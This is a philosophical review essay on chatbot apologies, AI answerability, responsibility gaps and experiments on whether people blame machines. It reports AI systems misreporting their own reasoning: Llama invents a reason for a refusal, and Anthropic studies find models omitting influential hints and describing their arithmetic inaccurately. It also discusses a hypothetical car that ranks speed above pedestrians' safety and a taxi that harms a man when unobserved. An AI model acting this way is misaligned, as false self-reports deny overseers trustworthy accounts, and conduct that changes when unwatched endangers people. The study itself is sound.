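The historian would naturally say she is angry with the character, which has a name and a manner and says "I apologise". But a company can replace the underlying model and keep the character, and the new model will then apologise in the same voice for what the old one did. She could also paste the whole conversation into a rival company's chatbot, with the replies presented as its own, and add her rebuke at the end. That chatbot might well apologise too, for a reference it never produced. If so, the apology depends on what the transcript contains, not on which system invented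 the article.

With human beings, we seldom have to choose what to blame. The assistant who made up the reference is the same person who goes red when the historian confronts him and who has to work for her tomorrow. The moral address argument assumes that the wrongdoer, the addressee and the one who can make amends are the same. In the chatbot's case, the best candidate is probably the model as it runs in this one conversation, in this one character, because that both produced the reference and received the complaint. A reproach during the conversation would then have a target of a sort. But resenting the chatbot next week would be hard to make sense of, because what produced the reference would no longer exist, and what survived would not be what she had addressed.

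### Words with nobody behind them

Magnus and colleagues compare chatbots' apologies to the recorded message that plays while you wait for your bank to answer the phone. They call this kind of all-purpose apology a *rote apology*. The opposite extreme is Nick Smith's *categorical apology*, an ideal with twelve features. These include accepting responsibility for the wrong, naming the moral principle that made it wrong, regretting it without reservation, promising not to do it again and feeling a suitable emotion, such as guilt. A chatbot can produce sentences that match nearly every feature, but Magnus and colleagues argue that its apologies are still always rote.

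Magnus and colleagues acknowledge that falling short of Smith's ideal doesn't settle whether a chatbot can apologise, because plenty of genuine human apologies fall short too. They also argue that apologising is doing something, not just reporting something, so it takes more than true beliefs. It also takes beliefs about *oneself*. When you hear someone say "I am angry", you conclude that the speaker is angry, not that you are. A chatbot uses "I" because its training text is full of people using it, and Magnus and colleagues doubt that repeating other people's first-person language can give it first-person beliefs.

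That doubt is reasonable, but children also learn the word "I" from other people. Where a chatbot's vocabulary came from doesn't settle the more important question of whether it can keep track of which errors were its own. The Copilot case is better evidence, because Copilot produced an apology when there was nothing to apologise for.

Pretending that a chatbot makes assertions can help us learn about wheat prices, just as pretending there is a hunter in the sky can help us find a real star near Orion's belt. Magnus and colleagues think that pretending a chatbot has apologised is usually pointless by comparison, because it directs our attention to imaginary feelings instead of the world. They allow that the pretence could be useful if the chatbot apologised more profusely for graver mistakes and refused to apologise when it had done nothing wrong. But the apology would then work like a warning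 light, and we would have no more reason to forgive the chatbot than to forgive the light.

Sparrow and Flenady go further and deny that machines can make assertions. They follow Brandom, who thinks that asserting something means committing yourself to it. If a colleague tells the historian that an article exists, she can ask how he knows, and he will be embarrassed if he made it up, because he is responsible for what he said. They argue that since a machine can't be responsible for what it does, it can't be responsible for what it "says", and so its output isn't testimony. They call this the *testimony gap*. In their view, the output is worthless as evidence unless a human being vouches for it.

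People often vouch for machines without our noticing. An engineer tests a thermometer, a manufacturer puts its name on it, and we believe the reading. A problem arises when nobody can vouch for the output. The chatbot's developer may say that its references are usually right, but nobody at the company has heard of this article. If the historian cites it in print, *she* vouches for it, and "the AI said so" may explain her mistake but won't justify the claim. We may also unfairly hold people responsible for outputs they had no way of checking.

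This argument can't help decide whether machines can be blamed, because it assumes that they can't, as Sparrow and Flenady openly acknowledge. Their separate reasons for that assumption concern bodies. They argue that we can tell remorse from irritation at being caught because we see it in people's faces and hear it in their voices. In their view, nothing that something resembling a filing cabinet did could show that it felt remorse rather than pretending to. But we sometimes judge remorse from letters, without seeing the writer's face. Sparrow and Flenady could answer that we understand letters only because we already know the kind of creature that writes them. That answer has some force, but even if it makes a chatbot's remorse hard to recognise, the remorse could still be real.

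Löhr, in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, starts from the same link between speech and commitment but reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. He imagines a future household assistant, Alexa 2.0, that keeps learning after you buy it. It promises to order a new product for you as soon as it comes out, and then doesn't. A promise is owed to a particular person, so you in particular have a complaint, but it isn't clear against whom. Many philosophers say that a machine speaks only as a proxy for the people behind it. Löhr agrees when you order chocolate through a voice assistant and socks arrive, since your contract is with Amazon. He doesn't think this works for the broken promise, because Amazon never made it, couldn't have predicted it and sold you the device with a warning that it would make mistakes. He calls the result a *speech act responsibility gap*, a promise or assertion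 for which nobody is accountable to the hearer.

Löhr thinks this leaves us with a dilemma. We can broaden our notion of responsibility to cover some chatbots, or we can conclude that they don't really speak, in which case we have no words for what they do. He prefers the first option.

The second is not as bad as Löhr makes it sound. We say that a clock tells the time, and that it is wrong, without supposing that it owes us an apology, and we can say "The chatbot told me the film started at eight" in the same way. Promises are harder, because clocks don't make them, and here Löhr has identified something new. People will plan their day around a sentence like "I'll order it when it comes out." But it doesn't follow that the machine has taken on an obligation. If a hotel's automatic system confirms a booking that no member of staff has seen, we hold the hotel to it. We could likewise hold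 companies to their chatbots' promises, whether or not they could predict each one. Löhr's example also depends on a device that really learns from its owner. A company whose chatbot has a fixed model and only keeps notes about you has less excuse for telling you to be patient.

Löhr reports a more specific reason for doubt from Patrick Butlin and Emanuel Viebahn. Perhaps someone makes assertions only if others keep track of their credibility, they are sensitive to this tracking, and losing credibility is bad for them. The historian will now trust her chatbot less, and a developer could make it sensitive to her ratings. But it is hard to see how her distrust could be bad for the chatbot unless the chatbot has interests of its own.

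### Systems built to give answers

Answerability is a middle ground between full accountability and none, because to hold someone answerable is to ask for their reasons. Tigard (2021), in *Technological Answerability and the Severance Problem*, argues that we could design some machines to meet this demand. He defines *technological answerability* as the capacity to recognise human demands for answers and respond accordingly. He has in mind everyday devices such as robotic assistants.

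Tigard's argument begins with the experience of living with machines that affect us but can't tell us why. When an algorithm refuses someone a loan, even its designers may be unable to explain the decision. Tigard thinks such experiences cut us off from the world, and that demanding and receiving answers would help to restore the connection. He thinks referring people to the company isn't enough, because we live with the devices rather than with their engineers.

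Tigard proposes a technological counterpart to answerability because it would be useful. He concedes that machines are not *truly* answerable, a status he ties to distinctly human capacities, and he doesn't claim that we ought to hold them responsible. He also anticipates the objection that machines with this counterpart might deceive us and further exclude us from decisions that affect us.

Another objection is that explaining an action is different from answering for it. Hubbs (2013), in *Answerability without Answers*, says that to answer for an action is to give reasons that at least purport to justify it. If a lift leaves you waiting for half an hour, a log of its movements may explain the delay, but it doesn't purport to justify it. Tigard can reply that a conversational system, unlike a log, can respond to a particular person's question, say what it took into account, and change its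 recommendation if she shows that it overlooked something. That resembles giving reasons, and it would give people much of what they want when they ask why.

Kropf (2026), in *Should Care Robots Answer?*, defends a similar view about robots that look after patients. He argues that a patient whom a robot has hurt may be entitled to demand an explanation from it, even though the robot isn't accountable. But Kropf also thinks a morally adequate explanation has to be sincere. A nurse who says he regrets a patient's injury but is secretly pleased about it has not given one. Current robots meet this requirement only in a minimal sense. Sincerity seems the right requirement to focus on, because a system that gives fluent but false reasons could leave us more cut off from the world than one that gives none.

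Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, would say that even a perfectly accurate machine couldn't answer for itself. He thinks a chatbot's wrong output isn't the chatbot's *mistake*, because the chatbot never undertook a commitment. Undertaking one means occupying a position in a practice where others can challenge you, sanction you and withdraw your standing. That position isn't a capability, so no experiment on a model could reveal it, which makes his view very hard to test. He leaves open whether future institutions could give an AI system such a position. If he is right, somebody still has to decide which systems are fit for it, and it would be strange to ignore whether their explanations are true.

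### Is the answer true?

Magnus and colleagues describe an exchange in which a user asked Meta's Llama model for links to its sources. The model refused, and when the user asked why, it said that links might violate copyright or look like endorsements. When the user objected that this made no sense, it replied that its training data contained no web addresses, that it had no insight into the reasons for the policy, and that it should not have made those claims. The model had apparently made up the first explanation, and the user had no way to check either one.

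Researchers can check, at least in simple cases, whether a model's written reasoning mentions what influenced its answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton, Radhakrishnan and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. When the hint led a model to change its answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning did so about 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek R1's about 39 per cent. Reasoning that omitted the hint tended to be longer, so the models weren't leaving it out to save space.

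Another Anthropic study, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), traced what happened inside Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the rough size of the total while another worked out that it must end in 5. When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it said it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens, which is how people explain addition but not what the model had done.

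These results suggest that a model's account of itself can be a plausible human explanation with no special connection to the process it is supposed to describe. But there is some evidence of a connection. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey recorded the pattern of activity that a concept produces in a model, added that pattern while the model was doing something unrelated, and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. Claude Opus 4.1, the best performer, detected and correctly named the concept in about 20 per cent of trials at the most favourable settings. It could not have done this just by rereading its own text, because the concept did not appear there.

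Lindsey also ran a test closer to blame, in which he put an out-of-place word into a model's reply and asked whether it had meant to say it. The model usually disowned the word as an accident. When he also added the matching pattern to its earlier activity, the model was more likely to accept the word as its own, and it sometimes made up a reason for it. So the model seems to have drawn on some trace of what it had been "about" to say, which is roughly what the historian's chatbot would need to do to admit that it had made something up. But that trace can easily mislead the model, since it had not chosen the word in either case.

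Fenoglio cites Lindsey's work, along with studies in which models trained to behave in a certain way could describe that behaviour when asked. He accepts that these show causal links between a model's inner states and its reports, but denies that those links make the reports commitments. The experiments are also limited by the models they tested, which all date from 2025 or earlier, so the percentages shouldn't be read as a fixed property of AI systems. Written reasoning that comes before an answer also differs from a reply to someone who asks "why did you do that?"

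People aren't very good at identifying the reasons for their own choices either. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson describe asking shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. Shoppers picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None of them mentioned position when explaining their choice, and nearly all denied that it could have mattered. In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked people to choose the more attractive of two faces, then used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected. Most of the swaps went unnoticed, and people explained why they had preferred a face they hadn't chosen.

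People also give false explanations of their behavior, and we don't exempt them from blame for that reason. So if false explanations show that models can't be answerable, they seem to show the same about us. But shoppers choosing between identical stockings have no good reason to report, so they make people look worse at explaining themselves than they usually are. A friend who borrowed your savings and lied about it generally knows why he lied. People can also be held to the reasons they give, even when those weren't why they acted. If a manager says she rejected an applicant for lack of experience, her colleagues can expect her to reject the next one with equally little experience, and she will feel some pressure to do so or admit she had another reason.

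A similar test would suit AI systems better than asking whether they have perfect insight into themselves. An experimenter could ask a chatbot why it recommended an article, and then change the case so that the stated reason no longer applied. If the chatbot says it chose the article because other researchers had reviewed it, it should stop recommending the article once it learns that nobody had. If it still recommends the article, the stated reason was not what led to the recommendation. A system that passed many such tests would have reasons that we could sensibly ask for and argue with, whatever we decided about guilt.

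The historian can try a cruder version. Suppose she asks the chatbot why it gave her the reference, and it replies that it confused two similar articles. She could ask which two. If it can't name them, she has some reason to think the explanation is invented too. If it names two real articles, each with the right surname and half the title, that is better evidence, but not proof, because a system that is good at finding plausible sources could also find two articles it might plausibly have confused.

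## Whether blaming an AI system could serve a purpose

Some of the benefits of blame seem not to depend on its target. The historian may also complain to a colleague about the chatbot that invented a source. The chatbot never receives this complaint, but the colleague may start checking references, and learns how much the historian cares about accuracy.

Altehenger and Menges (2024), in *The Point of Blaming AI Systems*, build an argument on this idea:

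1. Our practice of blaming people has several valuable functions.
2. If blame would still serve enough of these functions when we aimed it at another kind of thing, we have a pro tanto reason to blame things of that kind.
3. Blame would still serve enough of them if we aimed it at AI systems.
4. So we have a pro tanto reason to blame AI systems.

A *pro tanto* reason counts in favour of doing something, though other reasons may outweigh it. They use "function" to mean just something good that blame does for us. They limit the argument to AI systems that are agents in List's minimal sense, with something like beliefs and goals. They don't commit to a theory of blame, and they count open anger, silent resentment and calmly unfriending someone online as examples of blame.

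Their main example is a self-driving car that prioritizes getting its customers home quickly over the safety of pedestrians. They consider six functions that blaming such a car might serve.

### Effects on the car

*Retribution* means making the guilty suffer as they deserve, so blame can serve this purpose only if it harms its target. Altehenger and Menges doubt that blame could harm the car. It probably has no experiences, and even if it has desires, there is little reason to think that blame would frustrate them. It is also unclear what it would mean for the car to have interests or a quality of life. They don't claim to have shown that retribution against AI is impossible, but they wouldn't consider its absence a loss, because they reject the idea that a guilty party's suffering is good in itself.

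Blame can also *change behaviour* if the car or the people who maintain it respond to it. In one version, the car registers complaints and passes them to a human supervisor, who changes the car's priorities if the complaints seem justified. The car's part in this is small, much like a word processor's when its developers read bug reports and fix it. In the other version, the car learns from a large collection of blaming responses and then uses new ones to correct itself. Altehenger and Menges see no obstacle to this in principle. They even think it might work better than blaming people, because a machine that has learned from blame won't give in to temptation or try to blame someone else.

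However, the blame serves only as data here. A pedestrian who pressed a button marked "unsafe" would give the car the same information as one who shouted at it, probably more clearly. The car might also learn the wrong lesson. Gogoshin (2024), in *A way forward for responsibility in the age of AI*, points out that people may keep to the speed limit to avoid a penalty, without caring about the harm speeding can cause. Similarly, a car that learned only from complaints might become careful in busy streets, where witnesses complain, and stay reckless in empty ones. Such training could produce a car like Tesber, the taxi that ran a man over after registering that nobody was watching.

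### Effects on everyone else

Blame can start a conversation about whether something was wrong. If you blame a friend for a mean joke about you, she can explain herself, learn how the joke seemed to you and ask you to forgive her. Altehenger and Menges thought that the AI systems of their time, including ChatGPT, couldn't have such a conversation because they couldn't explain or justify their decisions. Engineers are trying to build "explainable" AI, whose decisions people can follow, but such a system might still not understand a complaint about its decisions.

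Altehenger and Menges argue that the conversation can go on without the car. People still discuss the wrongs of American slaveholders and German Nazis, who can no longer explain themselves or apologise. These discussions help the living recognise moral reasons and avoid similar wrongs. Pedestrians could likewise discuss the car's conduct with each other.

*Protest* requires even less of the target. When you blame someone for mistreating you, you declare that the treatment was unacceptable. Altehenger and Menges quote the philosopher Matt Talbert, who says such protest is "largely for the protester and for his fellow sufferers". You can protest against a cruel dictator who will never hear of it. Pedestrians who protest against the car's priorities can show themselves and others that their safety matters, even if the car understands nothing.

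Blame also *signals commitment* to moral norms, an idea that Altehenger and Menges take from David Shoemaker and Manuel Vargas. If you respond angrily to a colleague's racist joke, the victim learns that you are on their side, and bystanders learn something about your character. Much of this signalling happens behind the wrongdoer's back, in what Shoemaker and Vargas call "gossipy" blame. The signal is informative because angry reactions are often nearly automatic, and therefore hard to fake. Altehenger and Menges imagine a robot waiter that serves white customers before everyone else. Many of us would want to show the other customers that we object, whether or not the robot could notice. Altehenger and Menges expect this function to become more important as machines do more of the work people do now.

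The sixth function is *managing relationships*. According to T. M. Scanlon, to blame someone is roughly to judge that they have damaged your relationship and to change your attitudes towards them accordingly. Here the machine does have to be a party to the relationship. Scanlon thinks something qualifies if it can make decisions and can meet the relationship's standards regularly and not by accident.

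Stevens, the butler in Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *The Remains of the Day*, believes that a great butler takes the utmost care over the staff plan. If he became careless about it, his employer might give the job to someone else. Altehenger and Menges imagine an AI system in his place. It puts the staff plan first for a long time, then starts to prioritise searching the internet for deals. Its faulty plans lead to quarrels and unnecessary dismissals, so its users stop relying on it and order a new one. Altehenger and Menges answer the objection that Stevens is human by pointing out that we also revise our relationships with organisations and animals. A regulator may revoke a ferry company's licence after a fatal accident, donors may give Greenpeace less after one of its parachutists injures football spectators, and an owner may want to play less with a pet that has hurt her.

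On Scanlon's broad definition, replacing the staff planner counts as blaming it. But the users could have the same thoughts about a worn-out component, and a climber replaces a frayed rope without blaming it. Unlike the rope, the planner makes decisions, but that makes little difference to how its users respond. If Stevens's employer were disappointed in him, Stevens could mind and try to win back the employer's trust. The users' response to the planner looks more like good management, which is compatible with a purely objective attitude.

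### A reason to blame geysers?

If protest and signalling require nothing from the target, they seem to work just as well against a geyser. A town could gather every year to curse the geyser that had scalded its children. The ceremony would publicly affirm that the children mattered and show solidarity with their families. If premise 2 implies that the town has a pro tanto reason to blame the geyser, the conclusion about AI systems is much less interesting than it first seemed.

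Altehenger and Menges don't discuss this case, but their account of protest suggests a reply. The pedestrians object to the car's ranking of speed above safety. A geyser ranks nothing, so the town would be objecting to a priority that doesn't exist. This is a good reply, but it relies on the car having that ranking rather than on the usefulness of blaming it. The same fact is central to the case that some AI systems are blameworthy in the attributability sense.

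People can also protest against a thing without blaming it. Wheelchair users may demonstrate outside a town hall that has steps and no ramp. They stand up for themselves and show solidarity with each other, but they blame the council and don't resent the steps. Pedestrians could likewise protest against the car's priorities and blame the company that put it on the road. To support blaming the car itself, Altehenger and Menges would need to show that blame achieves something that objecting to the car's behaviour does not.

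The comparison with slaveholders and Nazis is also weaker than it looks, because they could once have understood the charge against them, and much of the conversation about them is about why they ignored it. If the car could never have understood such a charge, talking about it is more like talking about a dangerous road junction, which can be very useful without including blame.

### When useful blame doesn't fit

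Altehenger and Menges distinguish the question of whether it makes sense to blame AI systems from the question of whether AI systems can be blameworthy. In their view, blame is fully appropriate only if it is fitting, deserved and permissible. They note List's optimism that future AI systems could be responsible for what they do, but they don't rely on it. They also ask what would follow if no AI system could ever be blameworthy.

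Some argue that we might have good reason to blame AI systems even if they aren't blameworthy. People usually avoid blaming those who aren't blameworthy because blame hurts, and hurting them would be unfair or undeserved. If blame can't hurt an AI system, this objection doesn't apply.

That removes one objection to blaming the car, but resentment can be mistaken without being unfair to its target, as it is when someone resents a geyser. If somebody offered you a large sum to fear a harmless spider, the money would give you a reason to try to frighten yourself, but it wouldn't make the spider dangerous.

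Some of the good that blame does depends on people blaming sincerely, which is a problem for the view that accuracy doesn't matter much if blame does enough good. According to Shoemaker and Vargas, observers can learn from blame because it is hard to fake. If people blamed cars to make a good impression, observers would learn less. A pedestrian can sincerely resent the car only if she thinks it showed disregard for her, and the usefulness of her resentment is no evidence that it did.

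### Responsibility gaps

Whether blaming machines is useful would matter more if machines caused harms for which no human was to blame. In 2004 Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn can cause such harms, because their makers and operators can't predict what they will do. List quotes his claim that this produces a *responsibility gap* "which cannot be bridged by traditional concepts of responsibility ascription".

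In the best-known example, from Robert Sparrow's 2007 paper *Killer Robots*, an autonomous aircraft deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have made it clear that they want to surrender. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots*, an essay on Sparrow's argument, goes through the candidates for blame. The programmers may have warned the army that the aircraft could attack the wrong targets, and taken all reasonable care to prevent it. The commanding officer's orders didn't determine what the aircraft would do. Sparrow thinks punishing the aircraft would make no sense unless it could suffer in a way that we found morally compelling. But if it could, sending it to war would no longer spare us from risking lives that matter. He thinks we owe it even to our enemies that someone accept responsibility for their deaths, so using such weapons would be unjust.

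List denies that an AI system's unpredictability is enough to absolve its manufacturers and operators. He thinks people can be responsible for what the system does if they knowingly operated it, authorised its use or designed it. Even so, their combined responsibility may be less than we would assign to a human who had done the same thing. Similarly, parents greatly influence what their children become, but they aren't normally responsible for what those children do as adults.

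When people bear little responsibility for harm a machine causes, it doesn't follow that the machine is responsible for the rest. List points out that a hurricane may cause enormous damage for which people bear little responsibility, and that this doesn't make the hurricane responsible. To be responsible, an AI system would first need to be able to judge what is right and wrong and act on its judgements, and have enough information and control to do so.

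### Wanting someone punished

In *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap*, Danaher distinguishes between compensating victims and punishing wrongdoers. If a robot injures someone in a way its manufacturer could not reasonably have foreseen, the victim may be unable to prove negligence. The law could still compensate her through an insurance fund, or through strict liability, which makes a company pay even if it wasn't at fault. It is harder to fill a *retribution gap*, which arises when people want to punish someone for a harm but nobody deserves the punishment.

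Danaher thinks robots will make such gaps more common. He cites evidence that people tend to see events as the work of agents, that they will punish those who break a group's norms even when doing so leaves them worse off, and that they match punishments to blameworthiness. Robots will cause more harm as they take on more tasks, even if each robot is safer than the person it replaces. But they probably lack the mental states that culpability requires, and their makers will often have been neither reckless nor grossly negligent. If a large team built a robot, each member's share of the blame may also be tiny compared with the harm.

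A strict retributivist might see no problem here, since nobody who deserves punishment escapes it. Danaher accepts this, but he worries that people will want someone punished even when nobody deserves it, and may make a scapegoat of an engineer. In response, Kraaijeveld's *Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)* (2020) tries to undermine our retributive intuitions by explaining where they come from. Gogoshin isn't sure that this meets Danaher's worry. The doubt seems justified, because people may still want to see somebody in prison after learning why they want it.

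People might settle for punishing the robot, much as Basil Fawlty, in the sitcom *Fawlty Towers*, shouts at his broken-down car and thrashes it with a branch. Danaher allows that this might satisfy people if the robot seemed human enough, but he thinks they would be tricking themselves. He also warns that companies could take advantage of this by designing robots that attract blame, so that customers don't blame the company. As an alternative, he considers making senior managers answer for their firm's robots, as military commanders answer for their troops. The managers would be fairer targets of blame if the law made this clear in advance. Danaher thinks this approach might work, but he sees pitfalls.

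### Punishment without pain

The essay in The Gradient defends punishing the robots themselves. Its author imagines future military robots that feel no pain but have "machine guilt", an internal state that records that the robot did wrong and how serious the wrong was. This state makes the robot revise how it evaluates such actions, which is part of what guilt does in people. The author thinks such a robot could deserve blame, because it could acknowledge the wrong and report that it was changing.

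We punish people partly to deter them and others, to teach them, to condemn what they did and to restore trust. According to the essay, disabling or destroying a robot to express condemnation could serve the same purposes. The author calls this "punishment*" because punishment may, by definition, have to harm someone. If we find it unsatisfying only because the robot doesn't suffer, the author thinks we should question our wish to make wrongdoers suffer.

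However, the author also admits that engineers could design the robots to feel machine guilt and correct themselves as soon as someone told them about a mistake. Punishment would then teach them nothing, and its main remaining purpose would be to send a message to the victims and the public, who may not be satisfied by it. If an army scrapped the aircraft that had bombed the surrendering soldiers, the soldiers' families could reasonably object that the army had given up only an aircraft. Danaher observes that after the 2008 financial crisis, people weren't satisfied with fines for banks and called for individual bankers to be punished.

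### Making the machine pay

List's proposals are mainly about compensation and control. He thinks regulators should permit autonomous AI systems in high-stakes settings only if the systems are fit to be held responsible or legal representatives take full responsibility for them. Assets, financial guarantees or insurance could provide the money for fines and compensation to victims. For systems that can't be responsible, List suggests making their owners or operators strictly liable, which would also encourage the development of safer systems.

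A 2017 European Parliament report recommended exploring a legal status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated robots, under which they would be responsible for making good any damage they caused. List doesn't rule out legal personhood for AI systems, but he compares it to the legal personhood of companies, which exists because it is useful to us and doesn't require companies to matter morally in themselves.

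An injured pedestrian could be very glad of such an arrangement. But an insurance fund can pay her medical bills whether or not anyone resents the car, and its money has to come from people or companies. Altehenger and Menges likewise observe that fines and compensation leave out blame, so they think List's proposals are incomplete. His proposals could therefore close a compensation gap without settling whether the car is a fit target of blame.

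### Toyota without blame

Gogoshin accepts that AI systems can't be morally responsible and that responsibility gaps therefore arise, but thinks these gaps are neither new nor especially worrying. On this view, the main purposes of our responsibility practices are to encourage responsible behaviour and to get people to repair the harm they have done. Blame often serves these purposes badly. Gogoshin cites research suggesting that blame can weaken moral motivation and make it harder for people who misuse drugs to change. People who blame can also demand apologies and reparations that a poor or badly damaged person can't give.

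Gogoshin takes one example from the philosopher Bruce Waller. Toyota used to punish individuals for mistakes on the assembly line, so workers hid small problems until they became big ones. The company later began to treat reporting faults as a valuable contribution and to look for deeper causes, and its cars became known for their quality. According to Waller, air traffic control also made far fewer errors after a similar change.

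Gogoshin proposes that everyone with a legitimate stake in an AI system should help decide whether to deploy it, knowing what it does and how often it fails. They could then treat its mistakes as opportunities to improve it. If a self-driving car puts speed before pedestrians' safety, investigators should find out how it came to do this and why nobody noticed during testing. Engineers may be more willing to help if they don't expect to be sacked for what they reveal.

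This is a serious challenge to Altehenger and Menges, who describe the benefits of blame at length but say much less about its costs. Gogoshin's examples are most convincing when the people involved have made honest mistakes. A company that knew its car endangered pedestrians and sold it anyway has done something worse, and the people it injured can fittingly resent it. Gogoshin hopes to stop such companies before they deploy anything, but that won't always work. Gogoshin concedes that victims may be left with a "psychological gap" when there is nobody to hold responsible, though they often fail to get satisfaction from human wrongdoers too.

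### Who benefits when the machine takes the blame

Wasserziehr argues in *Don't blame AI for its mistakes* that treating AI as a moral agent makes us forget that it is a tool, built by people with their own interests. The more we humanise AI systems, the easier it becomes for their makers to avoid responsibility. Wasserziehr thinks we already encourage this when we say that chatbots "hallucinate" or call them companions.

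One reply is that we can blame both the AI system and its makers, because blame isn't a fixed quantity to be divided between them. List points out that treating companies as legal persons doesn't absolve their directors, and he thinks legal personhood for AI systems wouldn't absolve their makers either. He also insists that nobody should escape the consequences of a risky decision just because "the algorithm did it". This answers the worry about what the makers deserve, but they may still escape blame in practice if people direct their anger at the machine. Experimenters have begun to test whether this happens.

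Altehenger and Menges accept that the worry is valid but give three answers. First, they conclude only that we have *some* reason to blame AI systems, so it can still be right to blame the company alone. Second, there may be no human culprit to shield. Third, sometimes the culprit isn't there and responding to the machine immediately is important, for example to show solidarity with its victim.

The second answer is risky in practice. Just after an accident, people often don't know whether a person was at fault. Finding out takes an investigation, and a public that has already decided to blame the car may be less inclined to demand one. The third answer is more persuasive. A diner who sees the robot waiter ignore a Black family can't wait until the manufacturer is there to say something. But she could tell the family, "That's disgraceful, you were here first," and then call the manager. The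 family would know she was on their side, and the manager could do something about the problem.

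## Experiments on whether people blame machines

Experiments can help answer psychological questions, such as whether people who blame a machine go easier on its makers, how often people blame machines, and what they assume about a machine when they do. But experiments can't show that the blame is fitting. If most people resented geysers, that wouldn't be evidence that geysers are fit targets of resentment.

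Stuart and Kneer (2021), in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, accept this limit on their own work. They add that if many people came to blame machines, the habit would eventually gain moral and legal significance, even if it began as a philosophical mistake. Someone who thinks the facts about responsibility depend on our practice of blame might agree. But we would first have to know what the habit was, because a person who chooses 5 out of 7 on a blame scale may resent the machine, calmly disapprove of what it did, or only mean that it caused the harm.

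### Students who knew how computers worked

Friedman and Millett (1995), in *It's the Computer's Fault*, interviewed 29 male computer science students in California for 90 minutes each. The students considered one system that gives a cancer patient too much radiation and another that wrongly rejects a qualified job applicant. Seventy-nine per cent said that computers could make decisions, 45 per cent said that they could have intentions, and 83 per cent said at least one of these. Six students (about 21 per cent) consistently blamed the computer for the errors.

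When the students blamed the computer, 96 per cent of their reasons referred to its part in the events that led to the harm. When they blamed the designer, the operator or the administrators, 80 per cent of their reasons were that somebody had fallen short of a reasonable standard, for instance through negligence. So the students who blamed the computer seem mostly to have meant that it helped cause the harm, as we might blame frost for a burst pipe.

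Participants' reasons for not blaming fit Strawson's two kinds of plea, excuses and exemptions, surprisingly well. They excused people because those people had done their jobs adequately or had deferred to an authority. They exempted the computer because it wasn't the sort of thing anyone could blame, a reason they never gave for a person.

The group was small and unusual, and its members were thinking about the computers of 1995. One said somebody had already told the computer how to proceed for each kind of input, but this is much less true of systems that learn.

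### Losing twenty dollars to a robot

People may react differently when a machine does something to *them*. *Do people hold a humanoid robot morally accountable for the harm it causes?* (Kahn, Kanda and colleagues, 2012) reports an experiment in which 40 undergraduates each spent 15 minutes with a humanoid robot called Robovie. According to *Time*, each student had two minutes to find seven items in a scavenger hunt, with Robovie as the judge and a $20 prize for success. The researchers had rigged the game so that Robovie announced that some items were missing, however well the student did. If the student objected, Robovie gave replies such as "I'm sorry, but I never make mistakes like that."

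Most of the students argued with the robot, and some accused it of lying or cheating, according to Live Science's *Humans Willing to Blame Robots for Causing Harm*. In interviews afterwards, about 65 per cent held it at least somewhat morally accountable. The students considered it less accountable than a human being but more accountable than a vending machine.

Accusing Robovie of lying is hard to interpret as a remark about causes, because it implies that Robovie knew the right number and chose to give a different one. But arguing was also the obvious way to get the $20, and people say things in an argument that they later take back. The interviews partly answer this doubt, because most students still blamed the robot after they had time to calm down. If they were resentful, the researchers were better targets, since they had planned the false verdict.

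Kahn's experiment is old, and Robovie was unusually persistent in denying its mistake. A current chatbot would be more likely to apologise and agree that it had miscounted, which might make the student less angry or might make the refusal to pay more annoying.

### What the machine knows

Most later researchers have used vignettes, short stories that participants read online before they rate the characters. Stuart and Kneer gave 513 people in the United States a story about Jarvis, who manages a company's potato fields and uses a fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Some participants read that Jarvis was an employee, others a subcontracting company, and others a robot with artificial intelligence. The versions also differed in whether Jarvis knew about the pollution and whether anybody fell ill. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, how wrong the action was, how much blame Jarvis deserved,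 and what Jarvis knew and wanted.

Knowledge had by far the largest effect. Participants blamed Jarvis much more for polluting knowingly, and this was broadly true of the robot, the employee and the company. They also credited the robot with knowledge about as readily as they credited the employee. Stuart and Kneer let them say only that the robot "knew", in scare quotes, or that it "had information", but participants didn't favour these weaker descriptions for the robot.

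This is good evidence that blame ratings can measure more than causation. The robot spreads the same fertiliser whether or not it knows what the fertiliser does, so participants rating only its causal role should have given it the same score in both cases. Instead, they treated ignorance as an excuse, much as they would for a person. However, this doesn't show that they resented the robot, which hadn't harmed any of them. People can judge that a reckless stranger in a story deserves blame without feeling anything about him.

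When people in the story fell ill, participants blamed the robot less than the employee or the company. Oddly, they also blamed it less than when heavy rain had diluted the fertiliser and nobody was hurt. That second difference was only just statistically significant when the robot knew about the pollution, and it wasn't significant when the robot didn't know. Stuart and Kneer offer the plausible hypothesis that when there are real victims, people look harder for the human who is "really" responsible.

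Their story also described the robot as one "who can take his own decisions", which may have encouraged participants to think of it as a person. A second experiment, reported in Kneer and Stuart's *Playing the Blame Game with Robots* (2021), varied what the robot could understand. All 347 participants read that it knew of a 20 per cent risk of pollution and used the fertiliser anyway. The simplest robot had concepts of potatoes, dollars and yields but none of pollution or human health. A more sophisticated one also had those two concepts and could form hypotheses about what people were thinking. The most sophisticated also had something like emotions. For example, it had learned "distress" by associating it with a low battery.

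Participants blamed the simplest robot much less than the other two, but adding the quasi-emotions made no detectable difference. The result doesn't support Smith and Vickers's view that a target of blame needs emotions, although distress about a low battery is a poor substitute for guilt.

In *Blaming Humans and Machines*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2023) examined a different influence, participants' own opinions about whether blaming machines makes sense. They ran three studies, with a total of 1,153 participants, on AI systems whose decisions harm people. When a system gave an openly discriminatory explanation for its decision, participants blamed its developers and users more, but did not blame the system more. How unfair or harmful the decision seemed also had little or no effect on blame for the system. That blame depended on whether participants considered machines suitable targets.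 Participants who held this view blamed the system as much as they blamed the people, while the others tended not to blame it.

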